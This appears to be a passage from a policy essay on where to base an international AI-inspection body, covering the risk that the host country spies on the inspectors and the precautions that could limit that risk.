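The draft does not name a location for the technical body. Wherever it is based, the body will depend on the host country for protection. The Dutch operation of 2018 suggests that this includes watching for foreign agents, monitoring hotels and car parks within Wi-Fi range, and having allies who share warnings. An agreement could make some of these measures a legal duty for the host country, and could require it to tell the inspectorate about any threat within a fixed time.

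A host country that guards the organization's building is also well placed to spy on it. Its companies supply the electricity, telephone lines and cleaners, and its officials decide whether foreign inspectors get visas. If it also has large AI data centres, it has a motive to find out what the inspectors suspect. Even without opening a file, it could prepare for a visit if it learned which of its sites the inspectors had asked about.

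A seat in the United States, China or any other country with a large AI industry would therefore invite suspicion. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. Those countries would then be inspected too, which would make them worse candidates for the seat. A country with few chips would have less to hide, but its intelligence service might be too small to catch a team like the GRU's, which even the Dutch had help catching.

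Some precautions would reduce the conflict. The inspectorate could encrypt everything before it entered local cables, hire guards and cleaners of several nationalities, and have experts from rival countries search the building for listening devices. It could keep the team that inspects the host country in an office elsewhere, with its own network. Most importantly, it could keep little at headquarters that was worth stealing. The interview notes would still have to be stored somewhere, and files on people from the host country should be kept outside that country.
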